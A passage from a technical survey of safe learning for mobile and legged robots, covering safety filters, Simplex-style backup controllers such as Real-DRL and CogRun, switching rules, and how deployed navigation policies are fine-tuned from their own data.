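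In simulation, the wording of an instruction strongly affected the size of the forbidden zone. "Avoid the floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the size of the real one and left part of the mat uncovered. "Avoid the exercise station" produced a zone four times too large, covering most of the room. Timing also mattered. In one test, the new table took three seconds to compute, long enough for a robot to travel three metres at its simulated top speed of one metre per second. When the instruction came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot could not avoid the zone completely, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible. A robot that can stop could wait for the new table.

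Santos and colleagues combine old and new limits by adding a zone for each instruction and never removing any. No instruction can therefore make the robot ignore a wall, but none can reopen an area after spilled coffee has been mopped up either. A visitor who asks the robot to avoid "this whole area" may also close its only route, so a public site probably needs to restrict who can give such instructions.

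Dawood and colleagues use a second learning agent, called the supervisor, to make the adjustment. They replace the hard distance limits in their predictive filter with a penalty for each obstacle, equal to a weight divided by the obstacle's distance. In every cycle, the supervisor sets these weights and how closely the filter must follow the policy. The supervisor's reward includes a large penalty if the robot collides or gets stuck. Otherwise, it includes a penalty for departing from the policy's command, which is larger when obstacles are far away.

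They compared it with other methods in three simulated environments of increasing difficulty, training each method for a million steps in three separate runs. Some of the alternatives caused up to 200 collisions. The supervisor's filter caused almost none and let the robot reach more goals than the fixed filter did. The fixed filter, with its hard limits, caused none but let the robot reach the fewest goals in the two harder environments.

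"Almost none" is acceptable in a simulator but riskier around people, because the modified formula no longer sets a minimum distance. With a weight of 1, the penalty for passing an obstacle is 2 at half a metre and 10 at ten centimetres. With a weight of 0.01, those penalties fall to 0.02 and 0.1, which a strong enough proposal from the policy will outweigh. A learning agent therefore decides how close is too close, and the half-metre rule has become a preference. In another experiment, collisions increased when the supervisor was told where the goal was and rewarded for getting there.

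A design could let the supervisor, or a person on site, vary the clearance between 0.5 and 1 metre, while the control logic enforces a 0.5-metre minimum that neither the supervisor nor the navigation policy can change. Only someone accountable for the robot's safety could lower that minimum, and only to a setting that engineers have already analysed, with a record of who made the change and why.

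Even a stricter limit needs care when it takes effect, because the robot may already be breaking it. If someone raises the clearance to 1 metre while the robot is 0.8 metres from a shelf, the margin h becomes −0.2, and the barrier condition with κ = 1 becomes v ≤ −0.2. The filter then makes the robot back away at 0.2 metres per second or more, even if someone is standing behind it, unless the limit also covers the space behind the robot.

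## Handing control to a backup controller

A safety filter corrects one command at a time and leaves the learned policy in control, which isn't enough for some recoveries. For example, a four-legged robot that has begun to tip over needs a coordinated series of leg forces, and small changes to the policy's commands won't produce one. A backup controller takes over for the whole recovery and then returns control to the policy.

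### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind follow the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It has three parts. A complex controller performs the task well, but engineers can't verify it. A safety controller is simple enough to analyse but does much less, often only keeping the machine within its limits. Switching logic monitors the machine's state and selects which controller's commands reach the motors. In a robot that keeps learning, the policy is the complex controller and the backup is the safety controller.

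Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student can drive badly as long as the instructor can take over in time. As with a safety filter, the safety argument doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it still holds after each update.

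A system with a backup controller can easily be made safe by never letting the policy drive. The hard part, as Musau and colleagues note, is using the policy as much as possible without giving up safety. How well a system does this depends on when the backup takes over, what it can guarantee, and when it returns control to the policy.

### When to switch

One option is to hand over control at a fixed boundary inside the safety limits. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, combine a robot's deviations from its desired speed, height and posture into a single number, which is 0 when the robot is on target and 1 at the edge of its safety envelope. On their real four-legged robot, the backup took over when this number reached 0.65. The number grows with the square of the deviation, so 0.65 is about 81% of the way to the edge. The check takes a few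 multiplications, but it doesn't account for the command the policy has just proposed.

The alternative is to predict where that command would take the car. Musau and colleagues do this on a one-tenth-scale racing car. In every control period, their program calculates all the positions the car could reach if it held the proposed command for a short time, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances. It does the same for other cars, assuming they keep their speed and direction. If the car's possible positions include a wall or an obstacle, or overlap with another car's, the backup takes over. This is reachability analysis, as in the filters above, but the program runs it while the car drives and for one command only.

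The length of the prediction determines how early the backup takes over. Suppose the delivery robot heads for a closed door at 1.5 metres per second and must stop half a metre short of it. To do so, it must start braking at least 1.2125 metres from the door. A two-second prediction covers three metres of travel, so the backup takes over 3.5 metres from the door, which is far too early. With a half-second prediction, it takes over at 1.25 metres, which leaves less than four centimetres to spare.

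### What the backup must guarantee

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) sets three requirements for a backup controller. From takeover to hand-back, it must keep the robot within its safety limits and use only commands the motors can carry out. Before handing back control, it must also return the robot to a region where the policy can safely resume.

The backup must also be able to return the robot to a state from which the policy can resume. Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* that otherwise the backup will be in control most of the time, and the policy will have little chance to learn from its own actions. If a wheeled robot has braked to a stop 60 centimetres from a shelf, and the policy may resume only with a metre of free space, a backup that can only brake will keep the robot safe but leave it there until someone moves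 it.

The backup must also be ready to take over immediately. Cao and colleagues run both controllers continuously and discard the output of the one not controlling the robot, because the robot could go out of control before a backup that started computing only at takeover was ready.

### When to hand control back

If the backup takes over and the policy resumes at the same boundary, control can switch back and forth between them. For example, the backup might take over 1.2 metres from a shelf and reverse, and the policy might then resume at 1.2 metres and drive forwards. At 20 decisions a second, control could switch 20 times a second, and every switch jerks the robot and its load.

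The simplest remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for the two directions, such as taking over at 1.2 metres and handing back at 1.5. Another is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the backup keeps control. Cao and colleagues calculate theirs from how fast the backup provably works. If it shrinks the robot's squared distance from the recovery target to at most a fraction β of its previous value at each step, then getting from an initial value D down to δ takes at most

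τ = ln(δ/D) / ln β

steps, rounded up. With β = 0.8, D = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 11 steps. They used 10 on the real robot. A longer dwell time also produces more examples of safe recovery for the policy to learn from. Cai and colleagues' 2025 framework has a similar formula, which can require as few as three steps with their settings, and they also used 10.

A dwell time doesn't help if the policy would still drive into the shelf. The robot will back away, resume, approach the shelf again and repeat the cycle more slowly. While the backup drives, Musau and colleagues' program keeps checking what the policy would have done. It returns control only after 30 control periods in which the policy would have behaved safely, or 1.5 seconds at 20 periods a second.

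| Design | The backup takes over when | The policy resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Musau and colleagues | The predicted positions overlap with an obstacle | After 30 periods of safe proposals |
| Cao and colleagues | The combined deviation reaches 0.65 | After 10 steps |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 framework | A deviation passes 70% of its limit | After 10 steps |
| Mao and colleagues | A deviation reaches a set fraction of its limit | Once all deviations are below that fraction |
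| Cai and colleagues, forest robot | The robot breaks a stated limit | Once the robot is back within its limits |

The last two designs have no separate threshold or fixed dwell time to prevent rapid alternation.

### Real-DRL: limits, buffer and takeover

Real-DRL gives the most complete account of how a backup can protect a learning robot. Its *safety set* contains every state that satisfies the limits:

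−c < C·s < c

Here s lists the robot's deviations from its desired state, C selects the deviations that are limited, and c gives their limits. On a real four-legged robot, the forward speed had to stay within 0.6 metres per second of the commanded speed, and the body within 12 centimetres of the commanded height. Like the forest robot's safety set, this one covers only the current moment and is not the safe set defined earlier.

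The policy drives only in a smaller *learning region*, where every limit shrinks by a factor η between 0 and 1:

−ηc < C·s < ηc

The backup controller takes over when the state reaches the edge of the learning region, having been inside it one step earlier. The space between that edge and the safety limit is the buffer. With η = 0.6, the backup takes over when the body is 7.2 centimetres too low, leaving it 4.8 centimetres to stop the drop. Mao and colleagues include the buffer because sensing, computation, communication and the motors all take time.

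The backup then does the following:

1. It reads the current state, s(k), and builds a linear model of how the robot will respond to commands from there.
2. It sets a target, s* = χ·s(k), with χ between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.3, a robot whose body is 7.2 centimetres too low first aims to be about 2.2 centimetres too low.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a gain matrix F, which determines how strongly to react to each deviation.
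4. At every step, it applies the command a = F·(s − s*), using the latest state, until the robot is back in the learning region.

Most earlier backup controllers used one fixed model of the robot. Real-DRL computes a new model each time the backup takes over, because a robot on a slope or in mid-stumble responds differently from one standing level. In a simulation on ground covered with random stones, a backup with a fixed model couldn't keep the robot safe, but the backup with a recomputed model did, even when the robot was kicked.

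Solving the inequalities takes about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin (a small computer often used in robots) and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4. The robot acts every 33 milliseconds, so if solving began only at takeover, the new gains would arrive one step late on the Jetson and about four steps late on the Raspberry Pi. Cao and colleagues avoid most of this delay by solving continuously for the latest state, so a recent solution is always available. Mao and colleagues found that one solver's accuracy varied between computers, so they replaced it.

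### The assumption behind the guarantee

The linear model is never exactly right. The guarantee assumes that its error stays below a fixed bound, κ, throughout the region in which the backup works. Let V be the squared distance from the target, scaled so that the proof covers the robot as long as V is below 1. Mao and colleagues show that

V(next) < α·V + (1 + φ)·κ/φ

where α is the rate of recovery and φ is a design parameter. With the settings for their simulated navigation test, α = 0.9, φ = 0.2 and κ = 0.0008, this becomes V(next) < 0.9V + 0.0048. The backup pulls the robot in by at least a tenth at each step, while the model error pushes it out by at most 0.0048. V therefore falls towards 0.048 or less.

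Suppose the robot steps onto ice and the true error bound is 0.02. The push becomes 0.12 per step, and by the formula, V could rise to 1.2. The robot may still recover, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Nobody can measure κ in advance for ground the robot has never walked on, so Mao and colleagues accept that the bound will sometimes fail and add a correction. At each step, the backup controller compares its predicted state with the measured one and, if the error is too large, adds a command to cancel the error. The correction uses an error that has already occurred, so it comes too late for the first instant of a slip.

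The settings printed for the two walking-robot tests also fail the proof's conditions. The proof covers a region around the target whose size is a fraction θ of the limits, and the robot must be inside that region at takeover, which requires (1 − χ)·η < θ. In the simulated navigation test, the left side is 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, but θ is 0.3. For the real robot, the paper gives η as 0.6 in one place and 0.3 in another. A value of 0.6 fails the same condition. A value of 0.3 satisfies it but fails a second condition, which limits the effect of the model error, because a quantity that must be below 0.49 comes to 0.77. The settings for a third test, a simulated cart balancing a pole, satisfy both conditions. Either the paper misprints the settings for the walking robots, or the proof doesn't cover those two tests.

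### Learning from the backup's experience

Takeovers also produce training data. Real-DRL stores the policy's experience and the backup's in separate replay buffers. The backup's records are useful because they show how to recover from near-failures, but they are rare. If the backup has been in control 2% of the time, a random batch of 256 samples from a single buffer would contain about five of its records.

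The sampling rule increases that share when the robot is in danger. A safety indicator, V(s) (a different quantity from the V in the proof), is 0 when the robot is on target and reaches 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set. For a batch of N samples, the number from the backup's buffer is

N × (ρ₁·V(s) + ρ₂)

rounded up and capped at N, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are coefficients that the designer chooses. With 256 samples, a safety indicator of 0.25, ρ₁ = 1 and ρ₂ = 0, the rule takes 64 samples from the backup's experience and 192 from the policy's own. An indicator of 0.25 means that the robot is halfway to the edge. At the edge itself, all 256 samples come from the backup.

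With some coefficients, the rule barely changes the backup's share of the batch as danger rises. In the simulated navigation test, Mao and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.05 with batches of 512, so the backup supplied 26 samples when the robot was on target and 31 at the edge. On the cart, with coefficients of 10 and 0.1, the whole batch came from the backup once the indicator reached 0.09, or 30% of the way to the edge. The direct evidence for the rule comes from the cart. Under conditions that had made up only 10% of its training, a policy trained with the rule stayed safer than one trained from a single buffer. We can infer little from this about the nearly constant mix in the navigation test.

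### How well Real-DRL worked

Mao and colleagues trained a walking policy in a simulator at a commanded speed of 0.6 metres per second, then ran it on a real four-legged robot indoors at 0.35 metres per second. Both the frozen policy and a version that kept learning without a backup controller broke the safety limits. With Real-DRL, which combines continued learning with a backup, the robot stayed within them. The team also tested the policy with the backup switched off in the 1st and 20th episodes, each 15 seconds long. By the 20th, after about five minutes of walking, the policy could keep the robot safe on its own. In further trials, the complete system coped with kicks, pushes, computer faults and loads of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on the robot's back.

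The navigation comparison took place in a simulator, on uneven ground with obstacles and patches of ice. The policy started from scratch and trained for 4,500 episodes. Real-DRL then reached all four waypoints in 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy than the backup alone, which took 55.5 seconds. Four competing methods all fell or hit something.

The paper doesn't report how many times either test was repeated, and it gives only one value per method for navigation. A ten-second difference could easily be typical, but one can't tell from a single pair of times how much either one varies.

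The navigation guarantee covers limits on speed, body height and body angles, but not distance from obstacles. Avoiding a tree therefore depends on a separate planner and on how well the robot follows the planned path. The height limit is 60 centimetres either way, but the same model of robot stands about 30 centimetres tall in Cai and colleagues' 2025 simulations, so it could lie flat on the ground without breaking that limit. Only the other limits could reveal a fall. The 2025 framework limited only speed and height, and after 1,500 episodes of training the robot still hit an obstacle in its test. It finished the course in 48.6 seconds after 3,000 episodes and in 45.4 seconds after 4,500, compared with 59.3 seconds using the backup controller alone.

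### CogRun: learning entirely on board

The forest robot described earlier uses CogRun, a system that Cai and colleagues published in August 2026. All its sensing, learning and control run on an onboard 30-watt Jetson computer, so the robot doesn't need a wireless connection, which a forest may not have. The computer extracts visual features 100 times a second, in addition to the estimating, planning and learning described earlier. The fast backup and the switching logic run on the main processor and the slower policy runs on the graphics processor, so a slow training step shouldn't delay the backup from taking over.

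CogRun also changes how the robot uses the backup's experience. Instead of drawing records at random, it ranks them by how closely they resemble the current situation and by how often and how recently similar ones have occurred. It then takes the highest-ranked records from each buffer. A weighted average of the backup's actions in that batch gives a remembered action, which CogRun blends with the policy network's output:

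a = (1 − η)·a(network) + η·a(remembered)

CogRun averages the network's proposed action with a remembered backup action, weighting the remembered action by the robot's safety indicator η, which is capped at 1. If the network proposes 1 metre per second and the remembered action is 0.4, the robot gets 0.85 when η is 0.25 and 0.46 when η is 0.9. The policy's behaviour therefore shifts towards the backup's before any takeover, which should make the takeover less abrupt. However, averaging can also be dangerous. If the backup once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the average of the two actions may point straight at the tree.

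In the 30-metre forest task, the robot avoided falls and collisions while it learned, although the ground had hollows and leaf-covered holes. Within a few dozen trips, it reached the goal faster than the backup controller did alone.

The comparison with other methods comes from a second, harder task on a forest path of stones and packed dirt. Here the policy commanded the body's accelerations directly instead of its speeds. Over 20 consecutive episodes, CogRun had no falls and no collisions and completed 19. The remaining episode ended in a *dead zone*, a place the robot can enter but can't cross safely. Real-DRL completed ten, with seven falls, two collisions and one dead zone. Model predictive shielding, another method that pairs a learned policy with a backup, also completed ten, with six falls and four collisions. (What 20 episodes can prove is a question for the decision to keep an updated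 policy in service.)

Two of Real-DRL's three creators also built CogRun, so Real-DRL's seven falls probably weren't caused by a rival's careless implementation. The falls show how much a guarantee depends on its assumptions. CogRun's backup in this task included Real-DRL's physics-based controller, so the improvement may have come from a policy that reached dangerous states less often. The experiment can't separate this from other possible causes, but a simulation with an off-road vehicle offers some support for it. Over five runs of 60 episodes, ranked sampling earned higher rewards than random sampling, and blending raised them further.

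### How much margin CogRun leaves

CogRun's switching equation activates the backup only after the robot has left the stated safety set, and so has already broken a stated limit. Unlike Real-DRL, CogRun has no buffer that would trigger the switch earlier.

For obstacles, this follows mostly from how the limit is defined. A robot that breaks the 1.2-metre limit still has that distance to stop or turn, which is enough at low speeds.

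For body height, the margin is much smaller. The robot normally carries its body 30 centimetres above the ground, and the backup takes over when it is more than 15 centimetres too low. If the legs gave way completely, the body would reach that limit after 0.175 seconds and hit the ground about 0.07 seconds later. At 200 commands a second, the backup could issue 14 commands before impact, but in the 30-metre task it was a path planner, which can't hold up a falling robot. A learning region at 60% of the limit would trigger the takeover about 0.04 seconds sooner. That is little more than one step of Real-DRL's controller, though a slower stumble would leave more time. The absence of falls in CogRun's 20 episodes is therefore probably due more to what the policy had learned than to the switching rule.

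An engineer who adopts this design could keep the equation and tighten the set. If the true height limit is 15 centimetres, the set might use 9, with a different threshold for handing back control.

### The objection that backups are too cautious

A backup designed only for safety usually completes the task slowly, judging by the times of 55.5 and 59.3 seconds above. If it takes over too often, the robot loses most of the benefit of learning. For example, *Perception Simplex*, a design for self-driving cars, uses a simple laser-based detector that engineers can verify, and stops the car completely if the detector finds an obstacle the learned system missed. But the detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so a car parked at the roadside can bring traffic to a halt.

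Real-time reachability reduces unnecessary takeovers by making the prediction more precise. Musau and colleagues enclose the car's possible positions in boxes that are never smaller than the true range. The first calculation divides the prediction into ten time steps. If time remains, the program halves the length of the steps and recalculates, which produces tighter boxes. A box that wrongly touched a wall in the first round may no longer touch it in the second. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program estimates whether the next will finish in time. It runs on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee timing, and the team accepted an occasional missed deadline in return for more rounds.

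The method remains somewhat overcautious however small the boxes get, because it assumes that the car will hold its current command. As the car enters a bend, the method may predict a collision with the outer wall even though the car's controller would have steered further a moment later. The method also checks only where the policy's command leads, so engineers still have to show that the backup can avoid a collision from the point where it takes over.

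*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces caution by letting the learned system and the safety layer exchange information. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer reports which limit the action would break and requests another. If the new action passes the check, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer applies its own action. The proof of safety is short, since every learned action that reaches the vehicle has passed a check that never approves an unsafe one, and the fallback is safe by assumption. The stopping distance has to account for the time the extra request takes.

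The safety layer in turn uses the learned system's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one. Bansal and colleagues argue that this exception is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other, because a failure of the obstacle detector alone still can't cause a crash.

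The risk rises when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane-detection fault leads to an unsafe action 50% of the time, an unprotected obstacle-detection fault does so 80% of the time, and a lane-detection fault misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. If both faults occur, the chance of an unsafe action is 50% under Perception Simplex, 70% under Synergistic Simplex and 90% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues treat double faults as outside both designs' guarantees. But in their simulated car, both outputs come from the same neural network and the same sensors, so a dirty camera or an unfamiliar scene could plausibly degrade both at once.

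### The objection that a safe fallback may not exist

A robot may have no safe command left if the ledge under it is crumbling or if it meets a running child at a blind corner. No switching rule can help in such a state. Bansal and colleagues limit their claim by assuming that the vehicle starts in a safe set, as defined earlier, and that the safety layer can always find an action that keeps it there. The layer therefore never needs a fallback for states outside the set.

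Someone still has to show that such a set exists for the actual machine. For the car, the argument rests on a maximum speed. The laser-based detector is certain to notice an obstacle of height y at distance x only if

y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. Low obstacles are therefore certain to be detected only at close range. Take k = 0.1 and b = 0.1 metres for illustration. The detector is then sure to see a box 20 centimetres high only within one metre, a distance at which the delivery robot's stopping limit allows 1.23 metres per second. At its usual 1.5, it could meet a box for which it has no safe fallback.

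The argument also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It still holds for obstacles moving away, which covers much motorway driving, but not for people crossing a hospital corridor. Musau and colleagues include moving obstacles but assume that they keep a constant speed and direction, which isn't true of a pedestrian who suddenly turns. A prediction could allow for every direction a person might walk, but the backup controller would then take over more often.

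Real-DRL can also fail when its matrix inequalities have no solution for the robot's current state. Engineers need to decide beforehand what the robot should do then. It might use the last valid gains, or lower its body to the ground while it still has its balance. Either could increase the danger on a staircase, so the safest choice may be to keep a learning robot off the stairs until engineers have shown that its backup works there.

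## Updating the policy from deployment data

Control logic limits the damage a bad update can do, but whether the policy improves depends on how the robot learns from its records.

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *SELFI*, fine-tuned a navigation policy on a real wheeled robot in a café area, an entrance hall and a loop of office corridors. The policy had first learned from 80 hours of recorded driving among people. In each place it then learned for 15 laps or two hours. The work is no longer new, but it shows the whole procedure on a physical machine:

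1. **Record.** Three times a second, the robot makes a new record for the replay buffer.
2. **Score.** Software computes a reward from the robot's own sensors.
3. **Sample.** A learning program draws a batch of records, half from the new driving and half from the original 80 hours.
4. **Update the critic.** The program adjusts the critic to fit the rewards in the batch.
5. **Update the actor.** After every two critic updates, the program adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly.
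6. **Load.** About once a minute, the program sends the new actor weights to the robot.

Each record should also include the version number of the weights that produced the action and any correction the control logic made. Otherwise, engineers investigating a collision can't tell which of perhaps a hundred policies was running.

### Rewards without a human labeller

The robot makes three decisions a second, too many for a person to score by hand, so a formula scores them. Hirose and colleagues reward motion towards the next goal. They subtract 0.3 when the bumper registers a collision or the accelerometer registers a bumpy floor, and 0.1 when the robot estimates from camera images that the nearest person is less than half a metre away. One second that close to a person therefore lowers the total reward by as much as one collision.

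The robot in *AllDayNav* compares its camera view with a picture of the goal. It receives 10 points if it stops where the two are similar enough, and 2 points each time the similarity first passes one of three lower thresholds. It loses 0.01 points for each step and 0.1 for each collision. A collision therefore has the same penalty as ten steps, which take two seconds at the robot's five decisions a second. This means the robot scores higher by brushing past a chair if that saves more than two seconds.

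Automatic rewards also pass sensor faults on to the policy. If the bumper doesn't register a light touch against someone's coat, the critic learns that such touches carry no penalty.

### The actor-critic update

Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate for action a in state s. For each record in the batch, the learner computes a target:

y = r + γ · Q′(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and π(s′) is the action the actor would now choose there. Q′ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the targets from shifting with every update. If the trip ended at this step, the second term is zero.

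The learner then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce

L(critic) = average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

and the actor's weights to reduce

L(actor) = −average of Q(s, π(s))

The minus sign means that a lower loss gives the actor's choices a higher estimated return.

The critic learns from the recorded action a, whichever controller chose it. This makes the method *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from trips by older versions of the policy or by a backup controller. Real-DRL and CogRun rely on this when they train on the backup controller's experience.

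Suppose the robot is on the last step of the straight route through the mopped corridor. A critic trained on dry floors values going straight at 10, the reward for reaching the door. The robot slides into the trolley, so the target is −20. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, this estimate falls from 10 to 7. One step earlier, the critic values going straight at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. When the learner next samples that step, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and the estimate falls to about 7.7. The effect of the collision spreads backwards one step at a time, so the learner needs many samples before the robot's choice at the start of the corridor changes.

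### Which weights to change

Updating every weight gives the policy the most freedom to adapt, but also the greatest risk of losing what it has already learned. *Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a planned path by refining it over several rounds. All the learning took place in a simulator.

The pretrained policy reached 52.0% of its goals in homes it had not trained in. Retraining the output layer and the last five of the 16 layers that generate the path, which together hold only 6.8% of the network's 174 million weights, raised this to 58.7%. With two layers instead of five, success was 57.3%. Retraining the whole network left the average at 52.0%, and the results varied almost five times as much between runs.

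Another option is to freeze the whole network and add a small trainable branch. He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, copied the layers that relate the robot's possible paths to what it sees. They connected the copy through gates whose weights start at zero, so the branch has no effect at first and the robot initially behaves exactly like the policy that engineers have already tested. In simulated scenes with obstacles, the result succeeded in 57% of trips, compared with 39% when they retrained the layers that produce the action. (A trip with two collisions could still count as a success.)

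Retraining the later layers worked well for one network and poorly for another. The tasks and learning settings also differed, so engineers need to compare the options on their own policy.

Both teams froze the vision layers. He et al. argue that training these layers in a simulator would fit them to simulated textures and lighting, making them work less well on real images. But a policy can't learn to avoid something its frozen vision layers don't register. Hirose et al.'s robot still learned to avoid small and transparent objects, so its vision layers must have registered them.

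### Where the learner runs

MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* compares three ways to run the policy and the learner. A desktop computer can run both and send commands to the robot, but computing time and communication delay are unpredictable, so this suits only slow machines. A controller board on the robot has predictable timing but usually lacks the memory and processing power for learning. The third option runs the policy on the robot and the learner on a separate computer. The two exchange records and weights periodically, and learning never delays the policy.

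The control loop must not wait for training, because the robot keeps moving in the meantime. If a training step delays the delivery robot's braking by 0.3 seconds at full speed, the robot travels another 45 centimetres, which is nearly all of its half-metre clearance. If an update isn't ready, the robot should keep using its current weights. A crash in the learning program should not affect the control loop.

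Hirose and colleagues ran the policy on the robot and the learner on a workstation. In *AllDayNav*'s real-world tests, the policy ran on a remote server and sent commands to the robot over 5G. Losing the connection in this setup interrupts both driving and learning, so the robot needs a local controller that stops it when commands no longer arrive. Learning on board, as CogRun does, avoids this problem but requires a computer powerful enough to both run and train the policy.

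### When to load new weights

Learning affects the control loop when the robot loads the new weights. To load them safely, the robot copies them into spare memory, checks that the file is complete, and runs the new policy on stored observations to confirm that its commands are plausible. It then switches to the new policy between two control cycles and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

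Switching policies during a trip can cause trouble even if both versions are good. Suppose the old policy has begun to pass a pillar on the left, and the new one would pass it on the right. Switching halfway through the turn would send the robot across the front of the pillar. Switching while the robot stands still between trips avoids this and gives every version at least one complete trip.

Switching to new weights more often gives the learner data on its latest changes sooner. In Hirose and colleagues' experiment, if 15 laps took the full two hours, the robot used about eight versions of the policy per lap, so a good or bad lap would be weak evidence about any one version. A robot that changes weights only between trips can still send records during a trip, so the learner doesn't have to stop.

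### Why performance can fall at first

Policies often get worse early in fine-tuning before they improve. Hirose and colleagues counted how often a person had to take over from the robot on each lap. With two competing learning methods, the number of takeovers rose over the first few laps before falling.

A common cause is overestimation by the critic, which has data on some actions and must extrapolate the value of the others. The actor is trained to choose the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose ten steering angles are all worth 5 points, and the critic's error on each is random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. The actor picks that angle although it is no better than the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9, the overestimate also raises the target for the previous step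 by 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.4 points.

When a simulated robot tries an action that the critic overrates, it gets a poor reward and the critic's estimate comes down. On a real robot, that poor reward may come from a collision, or the control logic may have to intervene repeatedly to prevent one. Many algorithms, including the one that Hirose and colleagues adapted, train two critics and use the lower estimate, which reduces overestimation but doesn't eliminate it.

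Hirose and colleagues added a further safeguard by splitting the critic's estimate into two parts:

Q = J + Q̄

J is the objective the policy was trained to maximise before deployment. It uses a model of the robot's motion to score a planned path for progress, smoothness, and distance from obstacles and people. Q̄ is a small network that learns what J leaves out, such as the cost of driving over an uneven rubber mat. Its output starts close to zero, so the actor initially follows J and behaves much as it did before. With this design, human takeovers fell gradually, almost to zero by the 15th lap. Finding the right balance between J and Q̄ still takes trial and error on the real robot.

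### Whether to keep the old data

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for deciding whether the learner still needs the data from before deployment. The rule compares the average return of the recorded trips with that of the policy trained on them. If the policy is clearly better, the learner should protect the policy and can drop the data. If the policy is clearly worse, the learner should keep the data. If they are about equal, either choice should work.

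They tested the rule in simulation on 21 combinations of task and dataset, with tasks including walking, maze navigation and handling objects. They used three pretraining methods for each combination and ran each of the 63 resulting settings ten times.

| Policy compared with its data | Settings | Rule correct | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 0 |
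| Clearly worse | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule correctly predicted the outcome in 45 settings, or 71%. Always predicting the most common outcome would have been right in 27, or 43%. In 15 settings, the rule predicted a difference where the tests found none, or no difference where the tests found one.

Li and colleagues also examined the critic's loss and estimates. In a typical case where the policy was worse than its data and the learner dropped the data, the critic's loss on the old records passed 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps, and its estimates grew out of control. Where the policy was better than its data, the loss peaked at around 100 and the estimates stayed bounded.

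For policies that were better than their data, the most effective protection was usually a warm-up, in which the robot drives with the frozen policy for 5,000 steps before learning begins. This gives the first updates a reasonable sample of local experience. The warm-up beat keeping the pretraining method's built-in caution in 27 of the 32 settings. It takes about 28 minutes at three decisions a second and about four minutes at 20. It also suits safety-critical robots because the policy doesn't change during the warm-up.

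The study assumes that the old data come from the same task under the same physics, but a deployed robot often needs fine-tuning because something has changed. In the corridor, suppose half of each batch comes from dry floors and half from wet ones, and the robot can't sense the difference. The critic's estimate for the straight route will be about 3.8, halfway between 6.2 and 1.3. That still exceeds the detour's 3.1, so the robot will keep taking the straight route and hitting the trolley one time in five. Engineers could add a sensor for wet floors or remove the outdated records, but removing them might make the robot forget how to drive on dry floors.

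### Whether to pretrain the critic

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, found that pretraining the critic on old data helped little or not at all on six simulated robot-arm tasks, and in several it made learning worse. Where it did speed up the early stages, the advantage later disappeared. Every run started from the same pretrained policy, with either a pretrained critic or one with random weights. Pretraining the critic may therefore not prevent the early fall, even if a poor critic causes it.

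Their explanation is that a critic pretrained on old data estimates the return of the old policy, while fine-tuning needs estimates for a better policy. The two critics ranked actions differently even when the old policy succeeded almost every time. Three attempts to close the gap using only the old data failed, but more varied experience helped. The team trained several policies on the same data and let each one act before fine-tuning began, which improved performance by an average of 26% over ordinary critic pretraining. Doing this on a real robot would mean letting several less-tested policies drive, so it would need reliable control logic.

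The result seems to conflict with Hirose and colleagues' warning that an actor paired with an untrained critic quickly loses what it learned before. The choice of algorithm may explain the difference. In Dong and colleagues' main experiments, the pretrained policy kept suggesting actions, and a second network could change each suggestion only by a limited amount. An untrained critic could therefore lead to bad choices, but only among fairly sensible actions. It could do far more harm to an actor free to choose any action.

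### Imitating the robot's own data

Many pretraining methods train the policy to imitate recorded actions as well as seek reward. This keeps the policy close to its original behaviour as long as the old data stay in the training batches. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied learners that discard the old data but keep imitating. The policy then copies its own recent actions, including its mistakes.

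They used 35 simulated tasks, which included mazes and object handling, and three learning algorithms. Each run had a million pretraining updates followed by a million steps of online learning, with three runs per task. On average, all three algorithms did better when imitation stopped. For one of them, the team also varied when it stopped and measured the final success rate on two groups of tasks:

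| Imitation stops after | Moving two cubes | Moving a ball with a four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

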